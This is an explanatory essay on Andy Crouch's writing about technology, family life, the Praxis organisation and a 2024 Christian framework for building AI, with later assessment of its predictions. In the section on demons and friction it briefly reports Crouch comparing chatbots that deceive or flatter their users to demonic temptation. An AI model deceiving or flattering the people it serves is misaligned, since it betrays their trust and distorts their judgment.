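Crouch found Borgmann easier to follow than Wendell Berry, the Kentucky farmer and poet, because Borgmann admits that technology delivers much of what it promises and doesn't expect it to collapse. Borgmann's remedy is *ascesis*, or voluntary self-denial. He thinks people should gladly accept a cure for cancer but keep cooking for those they love, because the effort is part of what makes the meal worth having. Crouch's later books depend heavily on this distinction. They also share its main difficulty, which is that the person who decides which burdens are worth keeping may not be the one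 who carries them.

Crouch wrote the third piece, *A World Without Jobs* (Crouch, 2011), in response to the news in January that Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, was taking medical leave. The Wall Street Journal printed a revised version, *Steve Jobs* (Crouch, 2011), on 8 October, three days after Jobs died. In both, Crouch argues that Jobs's greatest talent was expressing a purely secular hope. He writes that in a decade of terrorism, war and recession, personal technology was the one thing that plainly kept getting better, and that even Apple's logo turned the bitten fruit, a symbol of the fall, into a sign of progress.

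Crouch's main evidence is the speech Jobs gave to graduating students at Stanford after his first cancer diagnosis. Jobs called death "very likely the single best invention of life", because it makes room for the new, and told the students to follow their own inner voice. Crouch respects the speech because it contains no empty promises, but thinks it offers little to people facing tragedy or evil. In January he imagined hearing it at the funeral of a nine-year-old girl who had just died in a mass shooting in Tucson. In October he compared it with the speech Martin Luther King gave the night before his murder, in which King said he had seen the promised land and might not get there.

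The endings also differ. In January Crouch calls Jobs's message a set of "beautifully polished empty promises", but in October he attributes that view to people of another age and leaves readers to decide whether technology is enough. State of Formation's *Steve Jobs and the Ascendance of Secular Culture* (2011) read the essay as a case that secularism is "just not enough". If so, the case is incomplete. A graduation speech would fail most people at a funeral, whatever the speaker believed. King's example shows that hope beyond death can sustain people who take great risks, but it doesn't show that people without that hope can't take them.

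### The Tech-Wise Family

The essays gave readers a diagnosis but few instructions. Crouch (2017) supplied them in *The Tech-Wise Family*, which he wrote at the urging of friends at Barna Group, a firm that does survey research on American religion and culture. He calls his approach "almost almost Amish". His family admired their Amish neighbours in Pennsylvania and ate the food they grew, but also owned at least ten Apple devices.

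Crouch says technology offers "easy everywhere", meaning that it makes tasks easier wherever people are. He doesn't object to this in much of life, but he thinks the purpose of a family is to make its members wise and courageous, and that people don't become either by having things made easy. He thinks solitude, silence and fasting build character much as weightlifting builds a muscle by briefly pushing it close to its limit. In Christianity Today's *How to Binge Watch Like a Believer* (2017), he gives the example of two children quarrelling in the back of a car. Giving each child a screen stops the quarrel, but they miss a chance to learn to put up with each other. Crouch adds that the screens mainly solve a problem for the parents.

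Since willpower often fails, Crouch also recommends "nudges", a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein for small changes in people's surroundings that make a good choice easier. He cannot ignore a television in a restaurant, so he sits where he can't see one. His family had no television until his daughter Amy was ten. Eighteen months after they bought one, he asked her how it had changed their lives, and she barely looked up from her book to ask whether they had one.

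The book has a chapter on each of ten commitments, which Ward, in *Andy Crouch’s The Tech-Wise Family*, lists in full. In brief, a family should:

1. develop wisdom and courage together;
2. create more than it consumes, and fill the centre of the home with things that reward skill;
3. turn off its devices for one hour a day, one day a week and one week a year;
4. put the devices "to bed" first at night and wake up before them;
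5. aim for no screens before the age of ten, at home or at school;
6. use screens together and for a purpose;
7. keep time in the car for conversation;
8. share passwords between spouses, and give parents full access to children's devices;
9. learn to sing together and rely less on recorded music;
10. turn up in person for the big events of life, including deaths.

The second commitment is Borgmann's hearth in modern form, with a piano or a craft table in the place of the fire.

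Barna surveyed 1,021 American parents of children aged 4 to 17 in January and February 2016, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Barna's *6 Tech Habits Changing the American Home* (2017) reports that 78 percent thought raising children was more complicated than when they were growing up. Children spent an average of five hours a day on electronic devices, although 60 percent of parents said they limited the time. Among parents of teenagers, 82 percent said their child took a phone to bed, and seven in ten parents slept beside their own phones. Forty-two percent agreed that devices significantly disrupted family meals. In a later article, Barna reported that only 13 percent said technology had brought joy to their lives.

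Barna's headline finding was that parents named technology as the main reason raising children had become harder. Barna put that question only to the 780 parents who agreed that it had become harder, and 65 percent of them chose technology, which is about half of the whole sample. When Barna asked all the parents what they found most difficult about family life, 33 percent chose monitoring technology, while discipline, time management and building moral character got 34 percent each. Parents evidently see technology as the biggest change, but not clearly as their biggest problem. A survey of existing habits also could not show whether Crouch's commitments would help.

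Crouch's daughter Amy is the nearest thing to a test case for his advice. In a foreword to the book, written at 16, she credits her upbringing with teaching her to find wonder in the world outside her phone. She admits she still scrolls aimlessly when she should be asleep or doing homework, and doubts that any parenting could have prevented it. In 2020 she and her father published *My Tech-Wise Life*, in which Amy, by then 19, gives her own account, again with research from Barna. Barna asked people aged 13 to 21 what they would most like to change about their relationship with their parents. According to Christianity Today's *Kids Want Parents to Spend Less Time on Screens*, the most common answer was that parents should spend less time on their devices and more time talking to them. That supports Crouch's repeated claim that the problem starts with adults.

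The first book won an award from Christianity Today, Crouch's former employer. A blogger at The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, called it "really first-rate". Other readers asked whom it was for. Marci Rae Johnson, who had been a single parent for several years, reviewed it for The Englewood Review of Books. She wondered what a mother could do when her child spent 40 percent of his time at his father's house, where there were no limits, or when television was the only babysitter she could afford. Crouch's suggestions for a room without devices included a grand piano, original art and a fireplace. Johnson also disliked his nostalgia for the hearth, which left out the women who spent hours cooking over open fires and the children who fell into them.

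Christianity Today's *Blessed Are the Rich* (2023) describes a youth worker named Austin at a church in Texas who had recommended the book for several years. The working-class families and single parents who tried it soon put it down because they saw that it "wasn't written for them and their lives". The writer, Bonnie Kristian, had also recommended it. She had followed Crouch's advice to move the television out of the living room, and only later realized that this requires having another room for it.

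Crouch partly answers these objections. He presents the commitments as starting points, expects families to set one or two aside, and says that his own family has kept them "fitfully at best". Many of them cost nothing, such as talking in the car, singing, or leaving phones outside the bedroom. This answers the objection about money better than the one about time. Tired parents use screens to get half an hour of quiet, and rearranging the furniture doesn't give a parent who is alone another adult to help.

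Marj Terpstra, an education scholar at Calvin College, made a different complaint in her Reformed Journal review, *The Tech-Wise Family* (2018). She thought Crouch treated devices as neutral and blamed boredom for habits that software companies deliberately create. This is too strong, because his introduction calls the makers of devices "absolute masters at the nudge" and describes how algorithms ration notifications so that users never tire of them. But he expects families to resist and asks little of the companies. Terpstra also considered the ban on screens before age ten extreme, since it would stop a class from adding its sightings of monarch butterflies to an international study. She found hardly any guidance for teenagers beyond the regular breaks, although an hour off each day leaves plenty of time for screens.

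### The Life We're Looking For

Crouch's 2022 book, *The Life We're Looking For*, begins by defining a human being. He draws on the Shema, the biblical command to love God with all one's heart, soul and might, to which Jesus added the mind. A review in The New Atlantis quotes his definition: "Every human person is a heart-soul-mind-strength complex designed for love." The four parts are roughly a person's emotions, inner depth, understanding and body. Nobody stops being a person by losing the use of one of them, because Crouch regards personhood as a gift that no one can take away. But a way of life can develop the four parts or let them waste away, and he judges technology by which of these it does. Riding a bicycle takes strength and attention, while a passenger on an aeroplane travels much faster but contributes nothing. Crouch calls such effortless power a "superpower", and Publishers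 Weekly quotes his warning that the ease "diminishes us as much as it delights us".

He traces the wish for such powers to magic. In a passage that Mind Matters (2023) reproduces, he says the alchemists wanted to command nature more than to understand it. Alchemy failed as science, but Crouch thinks the dream of commanding nature survived, and that modern technology is largely the use of science to pursue it. In a later essay, *Where the Magic Doesn't Happen*, he defines magic as the quest for "instant, effortless, impersonal power". "Impersonal" matters most to him, because magic lets a person get things done without dealing with anybody else.

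Crouch argues that money has a similar effect. In an extract from the book published by Christianity Today, *As for Me and My Household, We'll Resist Mammon* (2022), he compares two house moves. Friends carried the couple's furniture, including a very heavy sofa bed, into their first apartment, and twenty years later he still felt that he owed them something. When his wife took a job near Philadelphia, her college paid for professional movers. They did the work well for a fair wage, and he cannot remember their names or faces. Crouch says money promises "abundance without dependence", and he calls the power behind that promise Mammon, from Jesus's saying that no one can serve both God and Mammon. He notes that the Gospel writers kept the Aramaic word although Greek had ordinary words for wealth, and that early Christian teachers concluded that Jesus meant a demonic power. Crouch himself calls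 Mammon "a will at work in history". The New Atlantis suggests that readers who find this too spooky can call it Capital.

Crouch borrows from the theologian Craig Gay the claim that companies develop technology mainly for profit, which only sometimes coincides with people's good. For example, automated pumps benefit everyone by giving hospital patients precise doses of medicine, but an insurer that pays for the pumps could also use their data to decide whom to refuse to cover. Streaming services let anyone with a phone listen to most recorded music, but few musicians can live on what streaming pays them. Learning to play an instrument takes years of practice and patient teaching, which are hard to sell at a profit, so technology companies do little to help.

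#### Devices and instruments

Crouch wants people to choose instruments over devices, not to abolish technology. A telescope is an instrument. It lets people see much further than the naked eye can, but they still have to go outside, find the right patch of sky and know what to look for, and they see more with practice. It also takes nothing away, since they can still look at the stars without it. A device, in Borgmann's sense, gives the beginner everything at once, and the skill it replaces decays.

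Crouch's other example is harder to fit into this scheme. His friend Jessica Nam Kim nursed her mother through pancreatic cancer and then created ianacare, an app that helps carers organise practical support from friends and relatives. Crouch counts it as an instrument because it works on a human scale, meets a real need and avoids incentives that would work against its users. These reasons have little to do with skill. He is in effect applying two tests, what a tool requires from its user and what it is for, and they can give opposite results. A sniper's rifle passes the first, while the hospital pump, which spares nurses a tedious job, passes only the second.

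In the later essay he judges technology by where it is used. Vaccines and airbags are instant, effortless and impersonal, and he is glad of them. He objects to magic in the places where he thinks people's characters take shape, chiefly home, school and church. He says he would let technology companies have every other part of life if they withdrew completely from those three. This rule is easier to apply than the distinction between devices and instruments, but Kim's carers need their app in the home, which is one of the three places.

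The book plays down artificial intelligence. Crouch thinks new gadgets usually bring excitement, then unintended consequences, and finally boredom. He expected AI to end in "boring robots" rather than Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The book appeared in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Crouch was predicting how people would come to feel about these machines, so greater capability alone does not refute him. But in the later essay, written once students had language models, he raises a more pressing worry than boredom. He writes that a student who gets a model to answer every question gains the power to pass the test but misses the education. Praxis produced a separate framework for AI in 2024.

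#### The household as a remedy

Crouch returns three times in the book to a dinner table in Corinth, about 25 years after the crucifixion. Paul is there with several people named in the last chapter of his letter to the Romans, which he is finishing. They include his host Gaius, the scribe Tertius, the deaconess Phoebe, the city treasurer Erastus and a man called Quartus, who may have been a household servant. Roman society ranked them very differently and treated its slaves as less than persons, but at this table they ate as equals. Crouch believes that such gatherings slowly transformed the empire.

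He wants modern readers to build households of the same kind. He defines a household as a group of people, related or not, who provide for one another and know one another too well to hide. One sign that you belong to a household, he says, is that somebody moves more quietly when they know you are asleep. He thinks a couple with one or two children is barely big enough, even before the children leave. He suggests giving other people a key to the house, asking relatives to live uncomfortably close, and keeping up the "pods" in which families shared childcare during the coronavirus lockdowns.

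Crouch calls the shortage of households the "single proximate cause" of widespread loneliness. He points out that couples with children at home are now a minority of American households, but this shows only that one kind of household has become less common, and he considers that kind too small anyway. He also underrates what money can do for people in a bad household. Roman slaves depended completely on their masters. A wage from a stranger is impersonal, as Crouch says, but it also lets someone leave. He would reply that he is recommending *mutual* dependence, and that the Corinthian table is his model because its members recognised one another as persons, but he still needs to say more about what happens when members of a household stop doing so.

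The Christian Century found only broad principles in Crouch's advice, with nothing on how to give up social media or get a child off a tablet. The New Atlantis's reviewer admired the book and agreed with its diagnosis, but found the people in Crouch's examples so virtuous and enterprising that they were discouraging. "Salvation must be for normies, not heroes," he wrote. He also thought the remedy far too small, comparing it to three people putting on masks in a crowded, windowless room during the pandemic, and cited Hunter's view that change comes through networks of elites. Kinnaman gives some support to the point about scale in *Faith Tech and AI*, where he writes that parents still report the same troubles with technology years after *The Tech-Wise Family*.

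Crouch had answered part of this in the book. People can start building households, he says, without reforming Wall Street or the Federal Reserve, or even knowing what should replace them. He thinks most people who hope to influence a culture want to be a force, whereas Jesus calls his followers to be "a taste". The life he recommends would be worth living even if it changed nothing else. This is consistent with *Culture Making*, where he told Christians to leave the large outcomes to God. It also makes the comparison with masks less damaging, because a shared meal does some good for the people at the table no matter how many others stay away.

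Households are also his best answer to the earlier complaint about class. A single mother who shares meals and childcare with two other families needs the television less, and she doesn't need a spare room or a piano. But someone has to find the time to bring those families together. Crouch calls this work "patient, humble, and slow", and it will be hardest for parents who work irregular shifts or have to move every year.

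## Praxis, redemptive entrepreneurship and artificial intelligence

In 2018 Crouch joined Praxis, an organisation founded by two admirers of his book *Culture Making*. Dave Blanchard, the son of a Baptist preacher, had started and sold two companies by age 28 and then worked for the design firm IDEO. Josh Kwan was a journalist with an MBA who directed international giving for a Christian family foundation. They spent a year calling about 150 people who might mentor Christian founders, fund them or be founders themselves. According to The Gospel Coalition, mentors were easy to find, but some asked whether enough Christians were doing anything interesting. Blanchard and Kwan filled a first class of 12 in 2011 and named the venture after the Greek for "action".

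### How Praxis works

Praxis runs accelerators, programmes that train the founders of young organisations and connect them with funders. The first version offered six months of mentoring, help with business design, and introductions to investors and donors. In 2014 Praxis split it into one group for businesses and one for nonprofits, each with no more than 12 ventures so that the founders could get to know one another. The present version lasts nine months, with 12 days in person over three events and 25 hours online. According to Praxis' *Programs*, business founders pay $10,000 and may take $100,000 in capital, while nonprofits pay nothing and receive a $50,000 grant. Praxis also asks every participant to affirm the Apostles' Creed, an early summary of Christian belief, according to Praxis' *Our Mission*.

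Praxis sorts ventures into exploitative, ethical and redemptive, and defines "redemptive" as "creative restoration through sacrifice". One example is a car wash in the 2018 class, whose owners offered new workers a path to a management job paying $69,000 within 18 months. They also paid wages before each two weeks of work instead of after, to reflect the belief that people work out of gratitude to God and not to earn a reward. An ethical employer would pay on time, but these owners paid early and risked that someone would leave with the money.

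Praxis's own figures show its growth. The 2018 figures appeared in The Gospel Coalition's profile, and the later ones come from Praxis.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ventures | More than 150 accelerated | 303 active |
| Annual revenue of the ventures | $200 million | More than $897 million |
| Jobs | 2,800 full-time | More than 15,000 |
| Countries | More than 40 | 113 |
| Capital from investors and donors | $40 million | More than $190 million |
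| Survival rate | 92% | 92%, including ventures that others bought |

The survival rate is high partly because Praxis picks ventures that already have something on the market and adds new ones every year that have had little time to fail. None of the figures measures restoration. The car wash would add the same revenue and jobs to the total even if it went back to paying its workers in arrears.

### From scholar to partner

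Crouch met Kwan and Blanchard early on and thought they were doing what his first book had called for, helping people make more culture. In 2016 he became a "Praxis Scholar", speaking to founders and mentoring them, and on 1 March 2018 he joined full-time. In *Why I'm Joining Praxis*, Crouch (2018) wrote that the organisation's commitment to spiritual formation had encouraged him most. At the previous year's summit, the pastor Jon Tyson had spoken on the power of Mammon to an audience that included people who had built billion-dollar companies. Crouch was also glad to drop the title of "Scholar", because he considered himself not a scholar but "some combination of journalist, musician, and minister of the gospel".

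Crouch's job at Praxis fits less easily with *Culture Making* than he suggests. He argued in the book that nobody can plan large-scale cultural change, whereas Praxis looks for founders with "scale intent" and expects entrepreneurs to shape much of tomorrow's world. Blanchard answers that Praxis values faithfulness above results, which takes some pressure off the founders. That is close to Crouch's advice to leave large outcomes to God, but someone who invests $100,000 in a company can't be as detached from the result. With 250 mentors and 500 investors by 2018, Praxis also looked rather like the networks Hunter thought cultural change required.

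### The Rule of Life

One of Crouch's first projects as a partner was a rule of life, a set of habits that a community agrees to keep, as monastic orders do. Crouch was the principal drafter, though others contributed a good deal. Praxis released it in May 2018.

In the preamble to *A Rule of Life for Redemptive Entrepreneurs*, Praxis argues that entrepreneurs face particular temptations and compares them to Daniel, the biblical exile who trained for leadership at the court of Babylon. Daniel refused the king's food and prayed three times a day at an open window. *A Rule of Life* puts such habits before strategy or business models because they shape a leader's private motives, including the leader's attitude to power, prestige and wealth.

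Under the rule, founders should give away at least 10 percent of their gross income, pray daily and before major decisions, and put technology aside for part of each day. They should give up some authority so that others can advance, an idea from *Strong and Weak*, and seek economic and ethnic diversity among the people they mentor. They should also rest completely for one day a week, which The Gospel Coalition thought was the hardest demand for such driven people.

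Several of these habits resemble the commitments in *The Tech-Wise Family*, but they suit founders better than they suited the single parents who gave up on that book, because founders usually have some control over their calendars and other founders are trying to keep the same rule. Jessica Kim, who later created the app for carers, at first refused to join Praxis. By the time she joined, she had stopped making time for Bible study and was close to burning out. She says Praxis changed her life. Praxis only asks founders to consider committing to the rule, so those who most need a day off can decline it.

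### The pandemic essay

Crouch reached a much larger audience on 20 March 2020, a week after the coronavirus shut down much of the United States. *Leading Beyond the Blizzard*, which he wrote with Keilhacker and Blanchard, told leaders that they were "not going back to normal" and should redesign their organisations at once. They could keep the first few slides of their presentation, which explained whom they served and why, but everything after that, about how they did it, was open to question.

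The essay's metaphor began with Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, who had said the virus was a winter and not just a blizzard. Crouch added a little ice age, after the long cold periods in European history. *Strategies for winter*, from NCF, a Christian charity that manages donors' giving, summarises the three terms. In a blizzard people must shelter. In winter they can go out briefly and need to survive. In an ice age they have to adapt because things no longer grow as they used to.

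The essay predicted the pandemic's timing well. It forecast wintry conditions "likely through the end of 2021", or until a vaccine or natural immunity arrived. American vaccinations began in December 2020, but the Omicron variant still caused a huge wave of infections a year later. Collin Hansen, who interviewed Crouch for the podcast Gospelbound in early 2021, admitted he had first thought the forecast of 12 to 18 months ludicrous. Crouch took little credit, saying that plenty of experts had foreseen the same thing but that people in public office were not saying so.

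He was less accurate about the economy. He had thought a worldwide depression plausible and had expected supply chains to break more easily than they did. Instead, governments and central banks spent enormous sums, and the recovery was "K-shaped," with some people's fortunes rising while others' fell. Crouch told Hansen that he had not foreseen this. His own investments had gained 20 to 30 percent in a year, and most people who worked at screens were better off, while many who worked with things or with other people had suffered losses they might never make up.

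The ice age is harder to assess because Crouch kept extending it. The essay described one lasting 12 to 18 months, though it added that many assumptions would have to change for good. In the Calvin Institute of Christian Worship's *Leading Beyond the Blizzard*, a January 2021 conversation, he expected to feel the effects for at least a decade. By June 2022, in The Carey Nieuwhof Leadership Podcast's *CNLP 503*, he was talking about the rest of people's lives.

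By then he worried most about children and about trust in institutions. He said that children who miss school between the ages of eight and ten may never read fluently, and he suspected that the years from 13 to 15 matter as much for learning to get on with people. One teacher had told him that eighth graders could no longer hold a group discussion. His concern about lost schooling was well founded, but he based his prediction of "a hundred years of effects" on children's social lives on what friends in schools had told him.

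Praxis offers a small test of the essay. Its whole model had depended on flying people to small gatherings, and its staff had to replace that within weeks. Crouch said in 2021 that they would never give up some of the new methods. The present accelerator includes 25 hours online, which supports his claim, but it also includes 12 days in person, which suggests that much of the old model returned.

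### The 2024 framework for AI

In 2024 Crouch wrote a guide for Christians who build or fund products that use artificial intelligence. His collaborators were Blanchard, Mark Sears, who is a venture partner at Praxis, and the people who attended its Redemptive AI Forum. Crouch, Sears and Blanchard (2024), in *AI Doesn’t Have to Diminish Our Humanity*, start from six assumptions and admit that each takes some faith:

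1. Human beings alone bear the image of God, and always will. Science and technology are among the intended results.
2. People have corrupted that image through pride, magic and Mammon.
3. AI belongs to the "very good" world that God made, but it absorbs human distortions, partly from its training data.
4. AI will probably matter as much as the internet. It may matter as much as electricity, and could conceivably matter as much as agriculture.
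5. There will be no "singularity" in which AI replaces human beings, although AI could cause vast destruction, for instance by helping someone design a biological weapon.
6. The fantasy of superhuman machines can damage relationships and economies even if the machines disappoint.

Six directions for builders follow. Redemptive AI should:

1. inform human decisions without taking them over;
2. develop people's minds and extend education;
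3. respect the body, for example by letting people work through sound instead of at a screen;
4. serve personal relationships and never pose as a person;
5. make institutions more transparent and individuals' data more private;
6. benefit the world's majority, including speakers of languages with little training data.

The most practical example comes under the fourth direction. Many employers schedule hourly workers with no regard for their families. The framework proposes software that takes family commitments into account and produces a better timetable without losing efficiency. Suppose one worker at a shop collects a child at three o'clock and another looks after a parent in the morning. If the manager has given each the wrong shift, the software can swap them at no cost. If both need the same evening off, a swap won't help, and either the employer pays for a third person or one of the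 two has to work despite their family's needs.

More generally, respecting family duties rules out some timetables, so the cheapest timetable that respects them can't cost less than the cheapest overall. The promise of equal efficiency holds only if current schedules are wasteful or were planned without counting costs such as absences and resignations. Both are plausible, and a founder could test them with a single employer. The software also needs information about workers' private lives, which could conflict with the fifth direction. The framework's principle is that individuals should be known through what they choose to disclose, so workers should probably enter their commitments themselves.

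#### What events can test

The assumptions about God's image and human sin are theological, and no new product could confirm or refute them. The claim about a singularity is also partly theological. Crouch and his colleagues define a singularity as the replacement of human beings "in their unique role and responsibility" for one another and the cosmos. If God gave people that role, a machine could not take it over, however capable it became. But Crouch and his colleagues also make a claim about evidence, that there are no good technical reasons to expect a singularity.

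By December 2026 that claim was too strong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. This is a technical reason to take seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself without people, though it has not yet reached that point. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take until about 2040, still gave a chance of about 20 percent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

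The framework's other predictions have held up better. One was that AI would far surpass people in particular areas. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the result that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. AI also has more than a billion users, which already makes it comparable to the internet. The framework's comparisons with electricity and agriculture can't be judged after two years, since by its dates electricity took a century to spread.

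There has been no AI-driven mass destruction. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found that AI did not significantly affect whether 153 novices completed a set of laboratory tasks. But those models are now old, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats a newer model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The framework was right to include the danger, but it gave founders almost no advice about it.

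### Demons, friction and a coming disaster

Crouch discussed the framework's ideas in *Redemptive Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast released in October 2024 by the National Association of Evangelicals, an umbrella body for American evangelical churches. In the association's companion interview, he left more room for extreme outcomes than the framework did. He said that if AI came to exceed human intelligence altogether, people today could no more foresee the results than hunter-gatherers could have imagined cities and empires. He added that even such a system would not bear God's image, because the image belongs to creatures with frail bodies, made in love and for love.

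Crouch proposed "an angelology and a demonology for our age" to make sense of intelligence without a body. The Bible describes angels and demons as minds without bodies, and he thought the deceptive behaviour of some chatbots resembled the way demons tempt people. The comparison supports one theological point, that Christians have long believed in intelligent beings that are not human. It is less useful to an engineer, because a chatbot that flatters or deceives its users may have learned to do so in training, and changing the training may fix it.

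His main hope was that AI might let most people do their jobs on their feet, talking to it as they moved about, whereas earlier technology had made work sedentary. On the podcast he also recommended keeping the Sabbath, a practice he said will distinguish the people who flourish. NAE quotes him asking whether Christians really believe that love matters more than power.

In late 2025 or later, Crouch was putting more emphasis on what AI might take away. He said on The Echoes Podcast that "formation requires friction", meaning that people grow by doing difficult things. He borrowed the image of someone who takes a forklift to the gym and lifts the weights without getting stronger. He also recalled that Steve Jobs had wanted the computer to be a bicycle for the mind, but thought people had got something more like a self-driving car.

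He argued on the same podcast that AI systems cannot be persons, because a person is "loved into being" and these systems were only willed into being. One of the hosts pointed out that philosophers at Anthropic describe coaching their model much as a parent would, and asked what the difference was. Crouch answered by defining love as caring more about another's good than one's own, and said he would have stepped in front of a bus for his small son without thinking. This definition doesn't show that nobody could feel such love for a machine. His argument also makes personhood depend on what others feel, which is hard to reconcile with his view that personhood is a gift no one can take away.

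His most detailed recent statement is Barna's *Andy Crouch on the Future of AI, Faith & Spiritual Formation*, an interview from 2026. He called AI "potentially a disaster" and made several predictions:

- Within three to five years, most teenagers' best friend will be a chatbot.
- AI will play an essential part in a calamity on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001, with thousands of deaths.
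- Robots that can work in ordinary homes are more likely than he had thought a couple of years earlier.
- In 10 to 20 years people might depend on AI less than they do now, if they come to see it as too dangerous.

He linked the first of these to the pandemic, which had accustomed a whole cohort of young teenagers to conducting friendships through a screen.

Crouch's view of AI has changed in part. In 2022 he expected AI to end in "boring robots", and the 2024 framework said only that it might cause great destruction. His view of AI in education has changed most. The framework said AI could make "massive contributions" to education by arranging difficult tasks in the right order and supporting students through them. In 2026 he told Barna that technology is good for productivity and protection but harmful in places that form people, and that he saw no place for AI in the home, school or church.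 He had set the same limit on "magic" in an earlier essay. Applied to AI, it leaves little room for a founder who wants to follow the framework's second direction and build a tutor for schools.

The interview began with a survey finding that 49 percent of practising Christians said AI had helped them with personal growth in the past three months. Crouch was surprised that the figure wasn't higher. He thinks that fear, shame and guilt underlie most personal problems, and that people need to hear that they are not alone, that someone loves them anyway, and that they are forgiven. A chatbot can produce those sentences, but he thinks only a person can say them credibly. Forgiveness is his best example, since it has to come from someone with the standing to forgive. His case is weaker for someone who uses a chatbot to plan a hard conversation with a brother and then has that conversation.

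Crouch uses AI himself. He has asked Anthropic's model Claude to tidy the transcript of a conversation with his daughter Amy, with whom he was preparing a "digital rule of life" for release in late 2026. He has also given it about a hundred pages of his tax returns and consulted it about his rowing training. Two of these are household matters, so in practice he seems to decide when to use AI more by the kind of task than by the place.

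### The missing option

Praxis republished the framework, apparently in the summer of 2026. A reader asked how the developments of "the past couple of years" had changed its directions, and Praxis promised more articles on AI "later this summer and fall".

Another reader welcomed the framework but wanted it to include a sentence promising to reject the technology if it did people more harm than good. In a longer comment, a reader complained that the framework had nothing for ordinary users. Ethical products would have to compete with cheaper and less scrupulous ones, the commenter argued, so they would need customers willing to refuse the alternatives. The commenter's model was John Woolman, who persuaded fellow Quakers in the eighteenth century to give up slaveholding. Praxis conceded the point about users, saying that it was sharing this framework again with AI entrepreneurs in mind and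 that later pieces would consider "how and whether we adopt certain developments at all".

That is a fair account of the framework's scope, but entrepreneurs also decide whether to build something, and they have the most to lose by deciding against it. *Culture Making* allowed for refusal, since Crouch thought it right to condemn some things outright. Leaving out this decision fits the culture of Praxis, which Blanchard (2025), in *Moral Ecology as a Response to the Moment*, describes as having "a bias to action, not argument". It fits less well with Crouch's view in 2026 that society may one day turn away from AI, because a founder who took that view seriously would want to know which products not to build.

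### Current work

Crouch remains partner for theology and culture at Praxis, which describes him as a teacher, mentor and "framework builder". He is also a teaching fellow of Practicing the Way, which produces courses in spiritual formation for churches. In 2024 the NAE listed him as a board member of both the Council for Christian Colleges and Universities and Fuller Theological Seminary.

Praxis now offers some of its teaching to people who are not starting a company. The Praxis Course has six video sessions with guided reflections, for individuals or groups. Praxis says it is for anyone who wants to discover a calling as a "culture-maker". More than 3,000 people had taken part by 2025, while the accelerators for businesses and nonprofits admit 24 ventures a year.
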